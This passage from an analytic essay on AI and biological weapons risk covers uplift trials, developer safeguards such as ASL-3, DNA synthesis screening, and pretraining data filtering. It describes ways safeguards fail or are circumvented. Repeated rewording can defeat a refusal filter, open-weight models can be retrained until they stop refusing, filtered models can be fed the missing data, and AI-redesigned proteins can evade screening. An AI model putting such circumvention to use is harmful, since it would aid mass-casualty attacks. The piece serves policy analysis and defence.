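Critics object that trials of beginners test the wrong people. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, and someone with graduate training led Aum's biological work. The magazine article *Bio hazards* reports that the field lacks good data on whether AI helps people with biology experience more than it helps novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a London think tank, is particularly worried about people with some expertise.

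The same proportional effect can matter more among experts. In an invented example, 1,000 beginners each have a 0.1% chance of success and 50 trained biologists each have a 10% chance. If AI doubles everyone's chance, the expected number of successes rises by one among the beginners and by five among the biologists. A trial limited to beginners would miss most of the harm even if it detected the doubling, which would be very hard to do from such a low starting point.

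One early trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, did include experts. Access to a model raised the accuracy of experts' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the models were much weaker than today's. Still, the larger gain for experts hints that people who know what to ask get more out of the answers.

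*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Scientists also study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they show that the people whose requests most worry a developer may already know the basic techniques.

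### Refusing to answer

The leading developers quickly changed their judgement of the risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, recounts that in December 2024 researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. In May, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as others at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. It responded with stricter protections called ASL-3, which include tighter security against theft of the model and programs that check conversations for dangerous content.

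These precautions came before any large laboratory trial, and the planning tests measured only what people could write down. Anthropic said it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, which is a much weaker claim than saying it had found one. Acting on the weaker claim seems reasonable because a mistake might be irreversible.

Safeguards have to withstand repeated attempts. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. A company can reduce that chance by suspending users after a few suspicious attempts, provided it can detect those attempts. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily and that no law required it to.

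With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can't see the attempts or suspend anybody. The user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

### Weapons that defenders know, and weapons they don't

The reply that familiar harms are easier to handle is most persuasive for weapons. Governments restrict the special materials used in nuclear weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Public health laboratories test for particular diseases, and several countries keep stocks of smallpox vaccine. An entirely new agent would not be on any list, and no laboratory would have a test or vaccine ready for it.

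The delay could do great harm. If infections double every week, starting the response four weeks earlier means starting with one-sixteenth as many cases. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, partly because researchers had already studied related viruses.

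In September 2025, scientists reported that they had used an AI model to design whole genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. According to Wiblin, many of the viruses they built worked, some better than natural ones. These viruses don't infect people. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone can do the same with something dangerous.

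The model that designed the viruses was trained on genomes rather than human writing, so it was not an imitation-trained model in the sense used here. But an imitation-trained model can operate such a tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents increasingly to coordinate these tools throughout entire biological projects. Using the best available tool is a human-typical strategy. As with the search for unknown software flaws, a model could behave just as a human scientist would and still produce something that no defender had prepared for.

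Defences against known agents also have gaps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that controlling materials works much better against nuclear weapons than against biological ones, because biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature. A vaccine protects only the people who receive it in time, and most countries stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox decades ago, so most people can lack immunity to a disease that doctors know well.

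Screening of DNA orders is improving, but it shares a weakness with other detectors built for known patterns. AI tools can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks different. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to deal with this. Two were robust even when the order contained only short fragments, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz still considers new kinds of screening urgent. Even the best program can't catch orders placed with a company that doesn't run it, and Gounder describes gaps in both DNA screening and the American rules on risky research.

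How much these measures help depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state has its own scientists and suppliers, so other countries mostly have to deter it. Aum was somewhere between a lone attacker and a state.

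Some defences don't require anyone to know the agent in advance. Clean indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, and laboratories can search waste water for genetic sequences that are suddenly becoming more common. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen its resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

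### Taking the knowledge out of the data

Developers could also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Most safeguards suppress knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, notes that users keep finding ways around them. EleutherAI wanted a method that would still work after the developer had released the model for anyone to download.

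In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents likely to convey knowledge useful for biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents and a trained classifier to judge them. Their filter removed hazardous facts regardless of who might use them, unlike the experiment by Tice and colleagues described earlier, which removed text about how AI behaves. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

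O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier post-training methods. But 300 million tokens is tiny next to the hundreds of billions used in the original training, so an attacker with more text and computing power might get further.

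Anthropic ran a similar experiment that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing. The raw score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so if guessing gives 25%, the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose hardly changed, which is encouraging. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance on the harmful knowledge test that the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

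A larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains. Removing that biology too would make the model useless to doctors and vaccine researchers.

It is unclear how widely AI companies filter hazardous knowledge from their training data. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies could certainly afford filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about what they do.

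The main limit of filtering is that a model may be able to look up what it hasn't memorised. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use the missing information when they supplied it, as a search tool might. A company that runs the model on its own computers can block such searches, but somebody who has downloaded the model can connect it to any search engine or give it a folder of papers. Filtering then protects us only to the extent that the information is hard to find or the model is bad at using facts it has just read.
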